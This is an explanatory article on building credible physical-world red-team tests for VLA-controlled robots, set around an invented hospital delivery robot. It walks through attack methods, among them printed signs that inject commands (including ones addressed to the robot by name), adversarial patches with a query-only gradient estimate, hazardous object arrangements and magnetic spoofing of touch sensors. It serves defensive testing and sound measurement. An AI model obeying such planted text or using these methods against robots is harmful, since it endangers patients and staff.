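# Designing credible physical-world red teaming for robots and other embodied AI systems

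## What it means to red-team a robot in the physical world

Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to learn how it fails before a real attacker does. Security professionals do this to buildings and computer networks, and AI companies do it to chatbots, mostly by writing prompts that might draw out harmful text. Physical-world red teaming applies the practice to embodied AI systems, meaning robots, vehicles and drones that are controlled at least partly by a learned model. The tester changes the machine's surroundings, for example by taping up a sign or moving a box, but doesn't alter its software.

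Red teaming a robot also changes what counts as a failure. Chatbot red teamers mostly check whether a model refused a harmful request. *REDPHYS* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026), a platform for testing models on physical scenes, tests instead for functional errors, such as predicting the wrong motion for a gripper. A robot that never produces an offensive sentence can still drop a pan of hot soup on someone. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who launched the red-teaming organisation Convergent Robotics in 2026, consider direct contact with the world the most dangerous property of these systems because the consequences are often irreversible.

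### From camera image to movement

Roboticists call the learned model a policy. It takes in camera images, other sensor readings and usually an instruction in words, and it outputs movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write it as

$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the policy's full input at time $t$: the images, the instruction and the robot's state, such as its joint angles. $A_t$ is an "action chunk", a short run of $H$ future movements, and $\pi$ gives the probability of each possible chunk given that input. The robot carries out the chunk, its cameras take new pictures, and the policy computes the next chunk. In the experiments of *rMuscle* (2026), a paper on reducing the compute this takes, a task typically took between 4 and 40 rounds.

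A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that developers build by taking a model already trained on images and text, mostly from the web, and training it further to output robot movements. The term dates from RT-2, a 2023 Google DeepMind model. *MANGO* (2026), a paper on testing VLAs, explains that older robots split the work among separate modules for perception, planning and control, whereas a VLA connects perception to action within a single model. Some robots fall between these two designs, with a vision-language model that writes a plan in words and a separate controller that executes it.

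This loop makes the robot's surroundings a good point of attack, because anything in the camera's view becomes part of $o_t$, whether the robot's owner or a stranger put it there. Each chunk also moves the robot and the objects around it, which changes the next picture. A small early error can therefore grow, or the robot can correct it in response to the next picture, so a single wrong output is weak evidence of how the whole task will end.

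From here on, the example is an invented hospital robot with wheels and one arm. It carries meals and medicine to the wards through corridors open to visitors. It has cameras on its body and wrist and touch sensors in its gripper. A VLA turns their readings, plus an order such as "take this tray to room 12", into driving and arm movements. A separate, conventional safety system stops the wheels when something comes too close, and staff can halt the robot remotely. Real hospitals already use delivery robots. A Moscow pilot had passed 4,500 deliveries by July 2026, according to Москва 24's *Роботы выполнили более 4,5 тыс доставок в больницах Москвы* (2026).

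### What counts as environmental manipulation

Environmental manipulation is a deliberate change to a robot's surroundings, meant to make it fail or do harm, that leaves its software and instructions untouched. One example is a visitor taping a misleading notice to the corridor wall. The term excludes network intrusion, such as breaking into the hospital's network to send the robot false commands. *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala et al., 2026) points out that the Robot Operating System, software that many robots run on, has long-known weaknesses to such intrusion. The term also excludes jailbreaks, in which someone types or speaks a request worded to get past the robot's safety rules.

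Backdoors are hard to classify. An attacker who tampers with training can teach a policy to misbehave whenever a certain pattern appears, and that pattern may be a physical object in the room, such as a sticker. The sticker looks the same as one used in an environmental attack, but it works only because someone corrupted the model earlier. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists backdoors and jailbreaks separately from adversarial patterns and sensor spoofing, although a backdoor can also corrupt what a robot perceives. The distinction matters in practice because a visitor can put an adversarial pattern on a wall without any access to the training data, and a firewall won't prevent it.

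### Four families of manipulation

Misleading text works because models trained on language can treat words in the scene as instructions. Samarakoon and colleagues placed printed notes on a table where a robot arm was to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets, photographed the scene, and had three now-older models plan the next move. Across 1,800 attacked trials per model, the plan matched the attacker's aim in 27.0% of cases for GPT-4o, 29.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% for Qwen3-VL-32B. A note reading "Have a nice day!" never produced the attacker's result, so the attacks depended on what the notes said. Notes that imitated ordinary labels failed every time, while notes that claimed official authority succeeded in 57 to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, depending on the robot's instructions. Blanking out all text before the model received the image stopped every attack, but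 a robot that must read medicine labels cannot use that defence as it stands. Signs can also mislead a moving machine. In the CHAI study, they overrode the navigation of a small real car, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*.

Patterned patches carry no human-readable message. The attacker computes a pattern that pushes the policy's output in a chosen direction, prints it and places it in the camera's view. In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026), researchers told a robot arm to pick up a toy bee. It did so in all 15 trials without a patch, but with a patch on the wall and the same instruction, it picked up a watch instead in 8 of 15. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), an arm that was putting bread in a basket stopped when a printed patch came into view,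 resumed when the researchers removed the patch, and stopped again when they returned it. A policy with no memory would be expected to behave this way, and Kadam and Parsa note that most VLAs have almost none.

An attacker can make a robot cause harm by rearranging objects, even though the robot's camera image is accurate. Suppose a hospital visitor stands a full water jug on the corner of a folded cloth that the robot has been told to collect. The cloth is where it should be and the robot grasps it correctly, but the jug falls. *EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from such scenes. A careless nurse could create the same hazard by accident, but an attacker can search for the worst arrangement, so the frequency of such accidents is a poor guide to how often a deliberate attack would succeed.

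Interference with sensors corrupts the measurement itself. Earlier researchers used sound to blur camera images and falsify motion sensor readings. *PhantomTac* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on magnetic touch sensors, in which a small magnet sits in a soft layer above several magnetic-field detectors. Pressure shifts the magnet, and the electronics convert the change in the field into a force reading. Some manufacturers cancel stray magnetism by subtracting the readings of neighbouring detectors, since a distant source affects them all about equally. A small magnet very close to the sensor affects them unequally, so the subtraction leaves a difference that the electronics convert into a false force reading. The attack produced false readings in four commercial sensor models from two makers.

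They then hid magnetic tags under ordinary-looking stickers and tested two robots. A small arm had to grip a paper box and carry it away, and a Unitree G1 humanoid had to touch a vase with the back of its hand, then withdraw. Without a tag, each robot succeeded in all 20 trials. When a tag raised the force reading, the gripper stopped closing too soon and dropped the box on the way, and the humanoid drew back before reaching the vase. When a tag lowered the reading, the gripper squeezed until it damaged the box, and the humanoid pushed the vase over.

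The study's main figure, an attack success rate above 95%, comes from a narrower experiment that used only the arm and only attacks that raised the sensor's readings. The researchers shifted the grip a millimetre at a time and ran 20 grasps at each position. The rate held up to 8 millimetres off target and dropped at 9. The attacker is assumed to know the sensor's make and model and to have handled the object briefly beforehand, as a visitor could probably do with a meal tray. Both robots followed fixed paths under conventional controllers that react to force thresholds. Neither ran a learned policy, so the study does not show how a VLA that also receives camera images would respond to the same false reading. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking touch against other signals, such as the current drawn by the gripper's motor, but they did not test this defence.

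### What a test can claim

Red teamers of AI systems used to look for weaknesses and describe them. Increasingly, they also report an attack success rate, which is the share of attacked trials in which the attacker reaches a stated goal. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often draw conclusions that this rate cannot support. The paper's cases are chatbot jailbreaks, but its reasoning also applies to robots, where a test can support three kinds of claims.

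The most modest claim a red team can make is that a failure is possible. One documented case is enough to support it if something rules out coincidence, and the example of the arm that stopped and restarted with the patch does this fairly well. It is harder to show that a robot is safe. Even a hundred failed attacks do not prove it, because the next attacker may try something else.

A tester may also claim that one robot resists attacks better than another, or that a robot resists them better with a defence than without it. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two attacks on the same system, with success rates of 65% and 40%. The first succeeded more often in the attempts already made, but calling it the better attack is a claim about attempts nobody has made yet, and about what "better" means. They compare this to a medical trial that sets two-year survival under a new treatment against three-year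 survival under the old one, a flaw that adding patients would not fix. Testing one robot with a handwritten sign and its competitor with a patch that specialists spent weeks refining has the same flaw.

The most demanding claim is that failures will occur at a given rate, against a given attacker, in a given place. For this, Chouldechova and colleagues require a rule for what counts as success, a distribution of attack goals and a statement of the conditions under which the attacker works. Adapted to a robot, the quantity of interest is

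$$\alpha = \Pr\left(s(Y)=1 \mid E \sim \mathcal{D},\ \mathcal{C}\right)$$

where $Y$ is what the robot did and $s$ is the rule that marks it as a success for the attacker. $E$ is the scene, drawn from the deployment distribution $\mathcal{D}$: the places, lighting, objects, people and tasks the robot will meet in use, with how often each occurs. $\mathcal{C}$ is the attacker profile, meaning the knowledge, access, time, equipment, skill and number of attempts that the test grants. The measured success rate is only an estimate of $\alpha$, and $\alpha$ can move whenever $s$, $\mathcal{D}$ or $\mathcal{C}$ does. It also takes the attack for granted. How often hospital visitors try to sabotage a robot is a separate number, and no laboratory can measure it.

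A test is credible if its evidence supports the claim people make from it. The magnetic-tag experiments are good evidence that a sticker can make a gripper crush a box, but they don't show how many boxes a warehouse would lose in a year. A test can fail to support a claim in five main ways: the wrong attacker, the wrong conditions, the wrong system, the wrong measure, or too few trials.

How dangerous an attack is depends on the attacker's access and skill. *Hidden in Plain Sight* tested patches in simulation against OpenVLA, a widely used open VLA. The patches succeeded every time when their makers had full access to the model's internals, and 86.0% of the time when they didn't. Quoting the higher figure for a passing visitor would overstate the danger, and testing only with amateurs would underestimate what an expert could do.

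Test conditions can affect the result more than the attack does. Kadam and Parsa describe two VLAs that scored above 90% on a standard simulated benchmark but fell to 0%, with no attacker involved, once testers moved the objects slightly from their training positions. With a policy that brittle, almost any change to the scene will look like a powerful attack, and a result from one laboratory table may not hold on the next table, let alone in a busy corridor.

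Many tests also leave out the robot. Samarakoon and colleagues scored plans that models wrote from photographs, but no robot carried them out. Lou and colleagues scored answers to questions about images. These are component-level results, which describe one part tested alone. In the hospital, the safety system might stop the wheels before a bad plan did any damage, or the arm might fumble a harmless plan. Finding out what would happen requires a system-level result, which comes from testing the complete robot with its safeguards and supervision active.

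*Hidden in Plain Sight* reports an "attack success rate" of 23.5% with no patch and 39.5% with a harmless one. The rate appears to count failed tasks, and the policy fails some tasks even without an attack. A successful attack also may not cause harm. For example, nobody is injured when an arm takes a watch instead of a toy bee. A tester who wants to make claims about harm has to list the hazardous outcomes, such as striking a person or dropping a heavy object, before the first trial.

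Finally, the number of trials limits what a test can show. The patch that made the arm take the watch worked in 8 of 15 trials, while a patch built with an older method worked in 4 of 15. If the two patches were equally effective, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in four. The eight redirected grasps are enough to show that the attack can work on a real arm, but the difference between the patches is only weak evidence that the newer one is better.

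## Which attacker the test should assume

Before running a test, the tester has to decide which attacker to imitate and record that decision in an attacker profile. The profile has to state how skilled the attacker is, how much they know about the robot's policy, and whether they can show it images and watch how it responds. It also has to state whether they can get into the site, how long they can stay, what they can carry, how many times they can try, and whether they have to avoid notice.

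Changing one part of an attacker profile often changes another. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) varied the size of an adversarial patch in simulation. The robot completed about 80% of its tasks when the patch covered 3% of the camera image, but about 21% when it covered 10%. An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed can use the larger patch, so a tester who fixes the patch size also decides how willing the attacker is to be noticed. The number of attempts matters too, because a low success rate per attempt offers little protection against someone who can come back every day.

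### What access to the model is worth

The best-placed attacker has a copy of the policy, including its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Researchers call this full or "white-box" access. With the weights, an attacker can calculate how a small change to each pixel of a patch would alter the robot's movements, adjust all the pixels accordingly, and repeat. The attacker does all of this on a computer before going near the robot.

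With query-only access, the attacker can run the policy and see what it does, but can't look inside. They have to estimate the same information by trial and error. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, did this for a textured ball, 3 cm in radius, that lies in the workspace of a two-armed robot. Their method nudges every pixel of the texture up or down at random, then nudges each one the opposite way, and compares the two runs:

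$$\hat{g} = \frac{L(P + c\Delta) - L(P - c\Delta)}{2c}\,\Delta$$

$P$ is the texture, $\Delta$ is a random pattern of $+1$s and $-1$s, $c$ is the size of the nudge, and $L$ is the run's score. $\hat{g}$ is a rough estimate of how changing each pixel would change that score. On a real robot, across five tasks, the finished ball cut average success from 43.2% to 17.6% with a model called RDT, and from 60.2% to 28.4% with π0, a well-known VLA. Yang and colleagues compared the ball with an empty spot on the table rather than with a plain ball, so any unfamiliar object might have caused part of the drop.

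This attack needed a great deal of query access. The researchers ran 500 rounds for each of 26 pairings of model and task, with two attacked runs per round. That makes up to 26,000 simulated runs, which took about a week on one high-end graphics processor. At a minute each, the same runs on a real robot would take 18 days without a break. An attacker couldn't do that in a hospital corridor, so they would need a copy of the policy, or of the whole robot, to practise on. So would an attacker using the query-only method in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, which also estimated its direction from the actions the policy predicted.

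An attacker without such a copy can compute a patch on a substitute model and hope that it works on the real one. To measure how well patches transfer, Lu and colleagues computed one on OpenVLA and tried it in simulation on OpenVLA itself, retrained versions of OpenVLA, and π0, which has a different design and different training data.

| Policy under attack | Relation to the attacker's model | Tasks completed, no patch | Tasks completed, with patch |
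|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Same model | 76.5% | 0.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one version for all tasks | Retrained from it | 98.25% | 5.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, a version for each group of tasks | Retrained from it | 97.0% | 43.5% |
| π0 | Different family | 92.0% | 86.0% |

The attacker's skill and computing power stayed the same throughout, and the results differ mainly because some targets resembled the attacker's model more than others. Even the six-point drop for π0 may overstate the effect of the pattern, because Lu and colleagues give no figure for a harmless patch on that model. Some of their other results are labelled "physical", but the label refers to a substitute model trained on recordings of real robots, and those tests also ran in a simulator. Their evidence from an actual robot is three tasks, repeated three times, all of which failed with the patch in view.

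Yang and colleagues more than halved π0's success on a real robot with the textured ball, after practising the attack on π0 itself. The failed transfer attack in the last row therefore doesn't show that π0 is safe. The two studies used different tasks and objects, so they don't isolate the effect of access to the model.

An attacker can also have partial access to the system. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses "gray-box" for an attacker who has some components, such as the part that processes images, but not the rest. A realistic case is an attacker who has the VLA's "ancestor", the public vision-language model that its developers started from. Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker only the ancestor in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*. OpenVLA completed 68.75% of simulated tasks without a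 patch, 48.98% with a patch of random noise, and 33.2% with a patch computed on its ancestor. The ancestor-based patch therefore lowered the completion rate by about 16 percentage points more than random noise did.

A patch computed on the wrong ancestor could do no better than noise. Against π0.5, the successor to π0, even a patch computed on the right ancestor barely helped. The robot completed 93.6% of tasks with that patch, compared with 94.6% under noise. Pang and colleagues point out that concealing the ancestor makes this attack much harder. Concealment may not protect a developer for long, since an attacker could compute a patch for each popular public model and try them in turn.

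Written signs require the least access. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, assumed an attacker who knows the system's public name and can place objects near it, but cannot test anything on it beforehand. The attacker uses a language model to draft messages, another model to check which ones a machine can read most reliably, and a third to find places where a sign is likely to draw attention. On a small ground vehicle, the signs succeeded in 80 to 98% of navigation trials, depending on which of six models chose the route. Those models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. A trial counted as a success if the model's reply contained the attacker's word, such as "stop", which is a looser test than whether the attack caused harm.

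Knowing a robot's name can help an attacker control it. In a small preliminary experiment, Ling and colleagues told four models that their name was Nova and showed them an image containing a written command. All four obeyed the command when it was addressed to Nova and ignored it when it was addressed to Bob. Two obeyed when it named no one. Hospitals tend to name their robots and print the names on the casing, so a tester should assume that every attacker knows the robot's name.

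All four of these papers call their attack "black-box". The term evidently covers both an attacker who has run the policy thousands of times and one who has only read its name, so a test report should state what access the attacker had.

### How other fields choose an attacker

The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, rates attacks by difficulty. Evaluators give points for five factors, which EURO-MILS's *Addendum to CEM* lists as elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment. The window of opportunity is the amount of access to the target that the attack requires. GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a presentation by an industry group, gives the range for most of them. Time can add up to 19 points, for more than six months of work. Expertise runs from 0 for a layman to 8 for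 several experts, knowledge from 0 for public information to 11 for closely guarded secrets, and the window of opportunity from 0 to 10. Equipment runs from 0 to 9. The evaluator adds the points up:

$$S = T + E + K + W + Q$$

Here $T$ is time, $E$ expertise, $K$ knowledge, $W$ the window of opportunity and $Q$ equipment. A total of 0 to 9 counts as Basic, 10 to 13 as Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 as Moderate, 20 to 24 as High, and 25 or more as Beyond High. *Risk management-based security evaluation model for telemedicine systems* applies the same bands to medical technology.

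Each evaluation level is tied to one of these bands. At the second level, for example, a product must resist attackers with Basic potential. *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, from the Swedish defence procurement agency FMV, requires evaluators at that level to report a remaining weakness only if exploiting it takes Enhanced-Basic potential, the next band up. Attacks that need more potential than that are out of scope.

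The level also determines how much the evaluator should have read. Under the Common Criteria, an evaluator at the two lowest levels should be familiar with security mailing lists and bulletins, but need not know particular conference papers or university theses. From the third level up, the evaluator should search those too. This would matter for robots because much of what is known about adversarial patches comes from research papers, so a tester who applied the lower standard could leave patches out altogether.

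Smartcard evaluators score the work of discovering an attack separately from the work of repeating it, as the GlobalPlatform presentation shows. Robot testers should consider doing the same. Lu and colleagues designed their patch to be universal, so that one pattern works across many tasks and scenes. Computing such a patch takes a specialist, but once someone posts it online, anyone with a printer can use it.

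Nuclear regulators instead describe an attacker that sites must be able to defend against. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls this description the design basis threat and has had one in its regulations since 1979. Plants have to defend against it "with high assurance". The version that FindLaw published in January 2025 describes well-trained attackers who are willing to die and have help from an insider. They may carry automatic weapons and explosives, arrive by land or water, and attack through several entrances at once. The description also includes vehicle bombs and cyberattacks.

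The published rule doesn't give the number of attackers. In the 1990s it was three, plus an insider who supplied information but took no part in the attack, according to Nuclear Engineering International, which called the choice of attacking force a key issue in judging whether plants are secure enough. World Nuclear News's *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reported that an update to the rule covered attacks by land, water and internet but not by air. Somebody has to decide which attacks a plant's owner must be able to stop and which are the government's responsibility.

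A hospital could write a design basis threat for its robot in one sentence: the robot must not injure anyone, whatever a visitor with a backpack does during ten minutes alone in a corridor. This is less precise than a points score, but a hospital manager can understand it and argue with it.

Ratings for safes and doors specify the attacker's tools and time but not the attacker's identity. Under UL 687, an American standard for safes, a TL-15 rating means the safe withstood 15 minutes of work with hand tools and portable power tools. TRTL-30 means 30 minutes, with cutting torches allowed as well. Only time spent working on the safe counts. LPS 1175, a British standard for doors, shutters and other barriers, combines a letter for the tool kit with a number for the minutes, so a C5 door resists kit C for five minutes.

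The tools-and-time approach is attractive because another laboratory can repeat the test. It works quite well for object rearrangement, where the attacker does all the work on site, but badly for patches, which take a minute to tape to a wall whether they took an hour or a month to compute. A rating for robots would have to state preparation time and time on site separately.

### Three attackers for the hospital robot

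The passing visitor comes in during visiting hours with paper, a pen, tape and a phone. They know the robot's name and whatever they can find online that day. They can put up a note or move a water jug, but they have to look like an ordinary visitor and will probably get only one or two attempts.

The prepared outsider is a robotics specialist who spends a month on the attack. They never get to run the robot's own policy, so they rent computing power, work out which public model the policy probably came from, and practise on a substitute. They then visit the hospital a few times with different printed patches.

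The employee is a technician who services the robot and can copy the model from its computer. They have no research background but can run published attack code, and they spend a week preparing. They walk the corridors every day, so they can try the attack as often as they like without attracting attention.

Here is one way to score them with the Common Criteria points:

| Factor | Passing visitor | Prepared outsider | Employee with model access |
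|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day: 0 | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Sensitive: 7 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
| **Total** | **1, Basic** | **15, Moderate** | **15, Moderate** |

The outsider and the employee have the same score, but the robot might do much better against one than the other. The outsider depends on transferred attacks, which barely affected π0 in Lu and colleagues' simulations. The employee has full access, and attacks with full access reduced OpenVLA's performance to almost nothing. If a report said only that the robot had faced a "Moderate" attacker, readers couldn't tell which of the two the tester had tried.

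The employee's score of 15 is also odd because it makes the attack look much harder than it is for them. The scheme measures how hard an attack is, so it adds seven points for needing the model. That makes sense for a stranger, who would have to steal the model, but the employee already has it.

The scores also depend on the tester's judgement. If the tester decides that rented computing power is now standard equipment, both totals fall to 11 and both attackers drop into the Enhanced-Basic band. Other industries reduce disagreement between testers by writing their own definitions. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, does this for one class of hardware. A points scheme for robots would need similar definitions, covering at least model weights, rented processors and access to an identical robot.

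### Does the choice of attacker decide the result?

How safe a robot looks in a test depends on how strong the assumed attacker is. Readers have reason to question the result if a manufacturer could choose a weak attacker to make the robot look safe, or a critic a strong one to make it look dangerous.

A red team should test several attacker profiles and report the results for each separately, because an average would hide the differences between them. For example, if a hospital sees that the robot resisted attacks by visitors but not by a technician with access to the model, it can restrict that access.

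Separate reporting only works if testers look for the best attack available to each attacker instead of reusing the strongest attacker's patch for the others. In Lu and colleagues' simulations, an older attack was the most effective with full access, cutting OpenVLA's success rate to 0.0%. When transferred to the OpenVLA-OFT version for all tasks, the older attack left the success rate at 41.25%, while the newer patch cut it to 5.75%. A tester who reused the older attack because it worked best with full access would have badly underestimated what an attacker without that access could do.

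Testers can also check their results by comparing two attackers when one has everything the other has and more. The stronger attacker can always carry out the weaker one's plan, so they should do at least as well. If they do worse by more than chance would explain, the testers probably didn't try hard enough on the stronger attacker's behalf. This check doesn't apply to the outsider and the employee, because the outsider has more skill but the employee has more access.

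An attacker with little access can also be dangerous. The sign attacks on the ground vehicle worked in at least 80% of trials without any access to the model, and in the fruit-sorting experiments, notes that claimed official authority often changed the plan. Access seems to matter much more for patches than for text. A team that tests only the employee's patches could therefore miss a text attack that any visitor could carry out with a marker pen.

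Reporting by profile takes more trials, since each profile needs its own. It also leaves the hospital to decide which failures are serious enough to keep the robot out of the corridors, which testing can't settle. The hospital should decide this before it sees the results, so that it isn't tempted to dismiss whichever attacker beat the robot as unrealistic. The NRC similarly sets the threat before it inspects a plant.

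### Whether AI tools make attackers more capable

All three profiles assume a certain level of skill, and AI tools could make that assumption out of date. For the sign attack, Ling and colleagues had a language model write 100 candidate messages from a template. This saved some effort, but most people could write 100 short messages themselves, and the researchers didn't compare the model's messages with ones written by amateurs.

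*SABER* (2026) automates more of the attack. It trains a small language model to make VLAs fail by editing their instructions, with a limit of 200 character changes per attempt. These edits don't change the robot's surroundings, but a similar agent could presumably learn to propose signs or object arrangements.

These two papers show that AI can do some of an attacker's tasks, but not how much time or skill it would save a person attacking a robot through its surroundings. To measure that, researchers could give two groups of beginners the same robot and the same goal, allow only one group to use an AI assistant, and compare how often and how quickly each group succeeds. The most interesting task to test would be computing a patch, because that ability currently separates the prepared outsider from the passing visitor.

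Until there is a good measurement, testers can include AI tools in the attacker profile. A visitor with a phone can ask an AI model what to write on a sign, so the person playing the visitor should be allowed to do the same. The test report should name the model they used, because a later one might give better advice.

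## Building a trial that isolates the manipulation

Suppose a tester tapes a patterned patch to the corridor wall and the hospital robot then drops a tray. The patch may have caused the drop, but the robot sometimes drops trays anyway, and any unfamiliar picture on the wall might have disturbed it. A control trial helps separate these explanations. It matches the attacked trial in everything except the feature the tester suspects caused the failure.

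### How often robots fail without an attacker

Ordinary clutter can lower a robot's success rate as much as an attack can. *StageCraft* (2026) trained a small VLA to pick up a red cup in simulation, then tested it with extra objects that were not designed to confuse it. A version trained on 50 demonstrations succeeded 78% of the time with no extra objects, 21% with two and 0% with three. A version trained on 250 demonstrations dropped only from 95% with no extra objects to about 85% with three.

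More capable policies have the same problem. In *LENS* (2026), π0.5 fell from 85% to 50% in simulation when researchers added extra copies of the object it had to move. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), five or more objects near the target cut success by more than half across the policies tested, mostly because the robots went for the wrong object.

Many published attack success rates are failure rates, so they include failures the attack didn't cause. For example, *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024) reports an attack success rate above 43% over 100 trials on a real arm. The attack is powerful if that arm fails 5% of the time with a harmless patch in view, but it does almost nothing if the arm already fails 40% of the time under that condition.

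### Three versions of the same scene

For rearranged objects, the EnvTrap benchmark of Liu and colleagues shows how to build a control. Each test consists of three scenes with the same objects and the same instruction, such as "clear the desk":

- In the safe scene, the robot can remove the target object without harming anything.
- In the trap scene, a heavy object rests on the target, so it falls when the robot removes the target.
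- In the null-trap scene, the heavy object stands beside the target. The layout looks about as unusual as the trap, but removing the target does no harm.

Comparing the trap scene only with the safe scene would not rule out that any odd layout makes the robot clumsy. If that were the cause, the robot would also cause accidents in the null-trap scene.

To build the scenes, Liu and colleagues wrote a list of actions and the spatial relations that could make each one dangerous. A program then arranges the objects in a physics simulator. It can move an object by up to half a metre, but it can't add or remove any, and the target has to stay visible to the robot. Each set of three scenes then has to pass three checks:

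1. The program leaves the trap alone for 30 simulated seconds, and nothing may fall or spill by itself.
2. The program carries out the action that the instruction calls for. This has to cause the hazard in the trap scene, while the same movements have to complete the task harmlessly in the other two.
3. Five volunteers judge whether the layouts look plausible, and all five have to agree that they do.

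The program discards any set that fails a check and generates a new one. The finished benchmark has 143 templates in seven families of tasks.

Liu and colleagues tested five policies and two "world models", which also predict how the scene will change. Each model had 140 simulated trials per type of scene. Hazard rates ran from 78.6 to 92.9% in trap scenes and from 0 to 1.4% in null-trap scenes. The models seem not to have responded to the traps, since their first eight actions were identical in more than 90% of matched safe and trap scenes. Ten human volunteers who looked at pictures of 30 scenes recognised 96% of the traps.

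The benchmark also has a stricter score, which counts an attack as successful only if the robot completes the safe scene without harm and then causes a hazard in the matching trap. This avoids crediting the attacker when the robot can't do the task even in the safe scene. OpenVLA caused hazards in 80.0% of trap scenes but scored 62.9% on the stricter measure.

The result held on real robots. Liu and colleagues first ran OpenVLA and π0 on three families of tasks, with 60 trials per condition for each model, and found frequent hazards in the traps and almost none in the null-traps. A larger evaluation added a third policy, RDT, and covered all seven families, with 420 trials per condition. Hazards occurred in 82.4% of trap trials and 1.2% of null-trap trials. The robots were often incompetent, completing only 59.0% of the safe scenes without harm, but the low null-trap rate means that incompetence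 alone rarely caused the hazards being counted. Liu and colleagues don't describe randomising the order of the physical trials or hiding the condition from the scorers. Both would have been worth doing, although bias is unlikely to explain a gap of 81 percentage points.

Because of the second check, the robot's usual action causes harm in every trap in the benchmark. These hazard rates therefore mostly measure how often the robot goes ahead with that action. They do not estimate how often it would cause an accident in an ordinary room.

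The scenes might also reflect the researchers' own ideas about what is dangerous. To test this, they had GPT-5 invent hazards without showing it their list. It proposed an object lodged in a drawer gap and another in the path of a door. Three policies caused hazards in 101 of 120 trials with these two traps, so the weakness isn't limited to the original list. But these scenes also had to pass a trigger check, so they are no better evidence about ordinary rooms than the others.

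The control is also easier to interpret for some families than for others. Moving a heavy object off its support clearly removes the danger. But one example instruction is to put plastic in a heated pan. There the hazard seems to come from the instruction itself, and it's hard to see how rearranging the objects could make the action safe.

### A harmless patch as the control

The natural control for a patch is a harmless picture of the same size in the same place. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, which disguises its patches as ordinary images, includes this control. The table gives OpenVLA's failure rates on the four task groups of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. The attacker could only query the model.

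| Task group | No patch | Harmless patch | Adversarial patch | Adversarial minus harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 15.3% | 27.0% | 97.0% | 70 points |
| Object | 11.6% | 38.0% | 70.0% | 32 points |
| Goal | 20.8% | 26.0% | 76.0% | 50 points |
| Long | 46.3% | 67.0% | 74.0% | 7 points |
| **Average** | **23.5%** | **39.5%** | **79.3%** | **39.8 points** |

*Hidden in Plain Sight* calls the setting of the adversarial column "physical" only in Lu and colleagues' sense of the word. These patches were not printed, and the tests ran in a simulator. A printed patch did stop a real arm in a separate demonstration, but the paper gives no success rate for it.

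The researchers probably copied the no-patch column from an older study, *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, because the figures match to the decimal in all four groups. The other two columns appear to come from new runs, so the harmless patch would be the better baseline even if it didn't isolate the pattern.

If $f_a$ is the failure rate with the adversarial patch and $f_c$ the rate with the harmless one, the effect of the pattern is

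$$\Delta = f_a - f_c = 79.3 - 39.5 = 39.8 \text{ percentage points}$$

Measured against no patch at all, the effect would appear to be 55.8 points. The extra 16 points come from having any picture there. A tester can also ask what share of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded the attack spoiled:

$$\frac{f_a - f_c}{1 - f_c} = \frac{0.398}{0.605} \approx 66\%$$

This assumes that the attack never makes a run succeed that would otherwise have failed. Either way, the attack had a large effect on average, but not on every kind of task. With the pattern present, OpenVLA failed 76% of the Goal tasks and 74% of the Long tasks. The pattern raised the failure rate by 50 percentage points on the Goal tasks but only 7 on the Long tasks, which OpenVLA usually failed even without it.

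The control also shows that one attack had no measurable effect. The researchers adapted an older method to work with the same limited access, and its "attack success rate" was 39.3%, compared with 39.5% for the harmless patch.

A tester has to measure the control failure rate rather than take it from another study. On the same model and benchmark, patches of random noise produced average failure rates of 28.3% in the 2024 study and 46.7% in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). Different patch positions in the image may explain part of the gap. The attack in *Hidden in Plain Sight* would seem to add 51 percentage points to the failure rate if the lower figure were the control, but about 33 if the higher one were.

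Controls also help in judging defences. The 2025 study retrained the part of OpenVLA that processes images so that patches would disturb it less. The retrained policy failed 26.8% of tasks with no patch, 27.2% with random noise and 65.8% with the adversarial patch. The retraining had largely removed the model's sensitivity to odd patches in general, but much of its weakness to the attack remained.

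Another way to isolate an attack is to count only the specific behaviour the attacker wanted, since a robot is less likely to produce it by chance. *Hidden in Plain Sight* reports that the robot's actions matched the attacker's target in 67.3% of steps under the limited-access attack, against 25.0% in runs with no patch. The researchers conclude that the patch's pattern caused this, not the mere presence of a patch. But a comparison with no-patch runs can't rule out that a harmless picture would also make the robot freeze.

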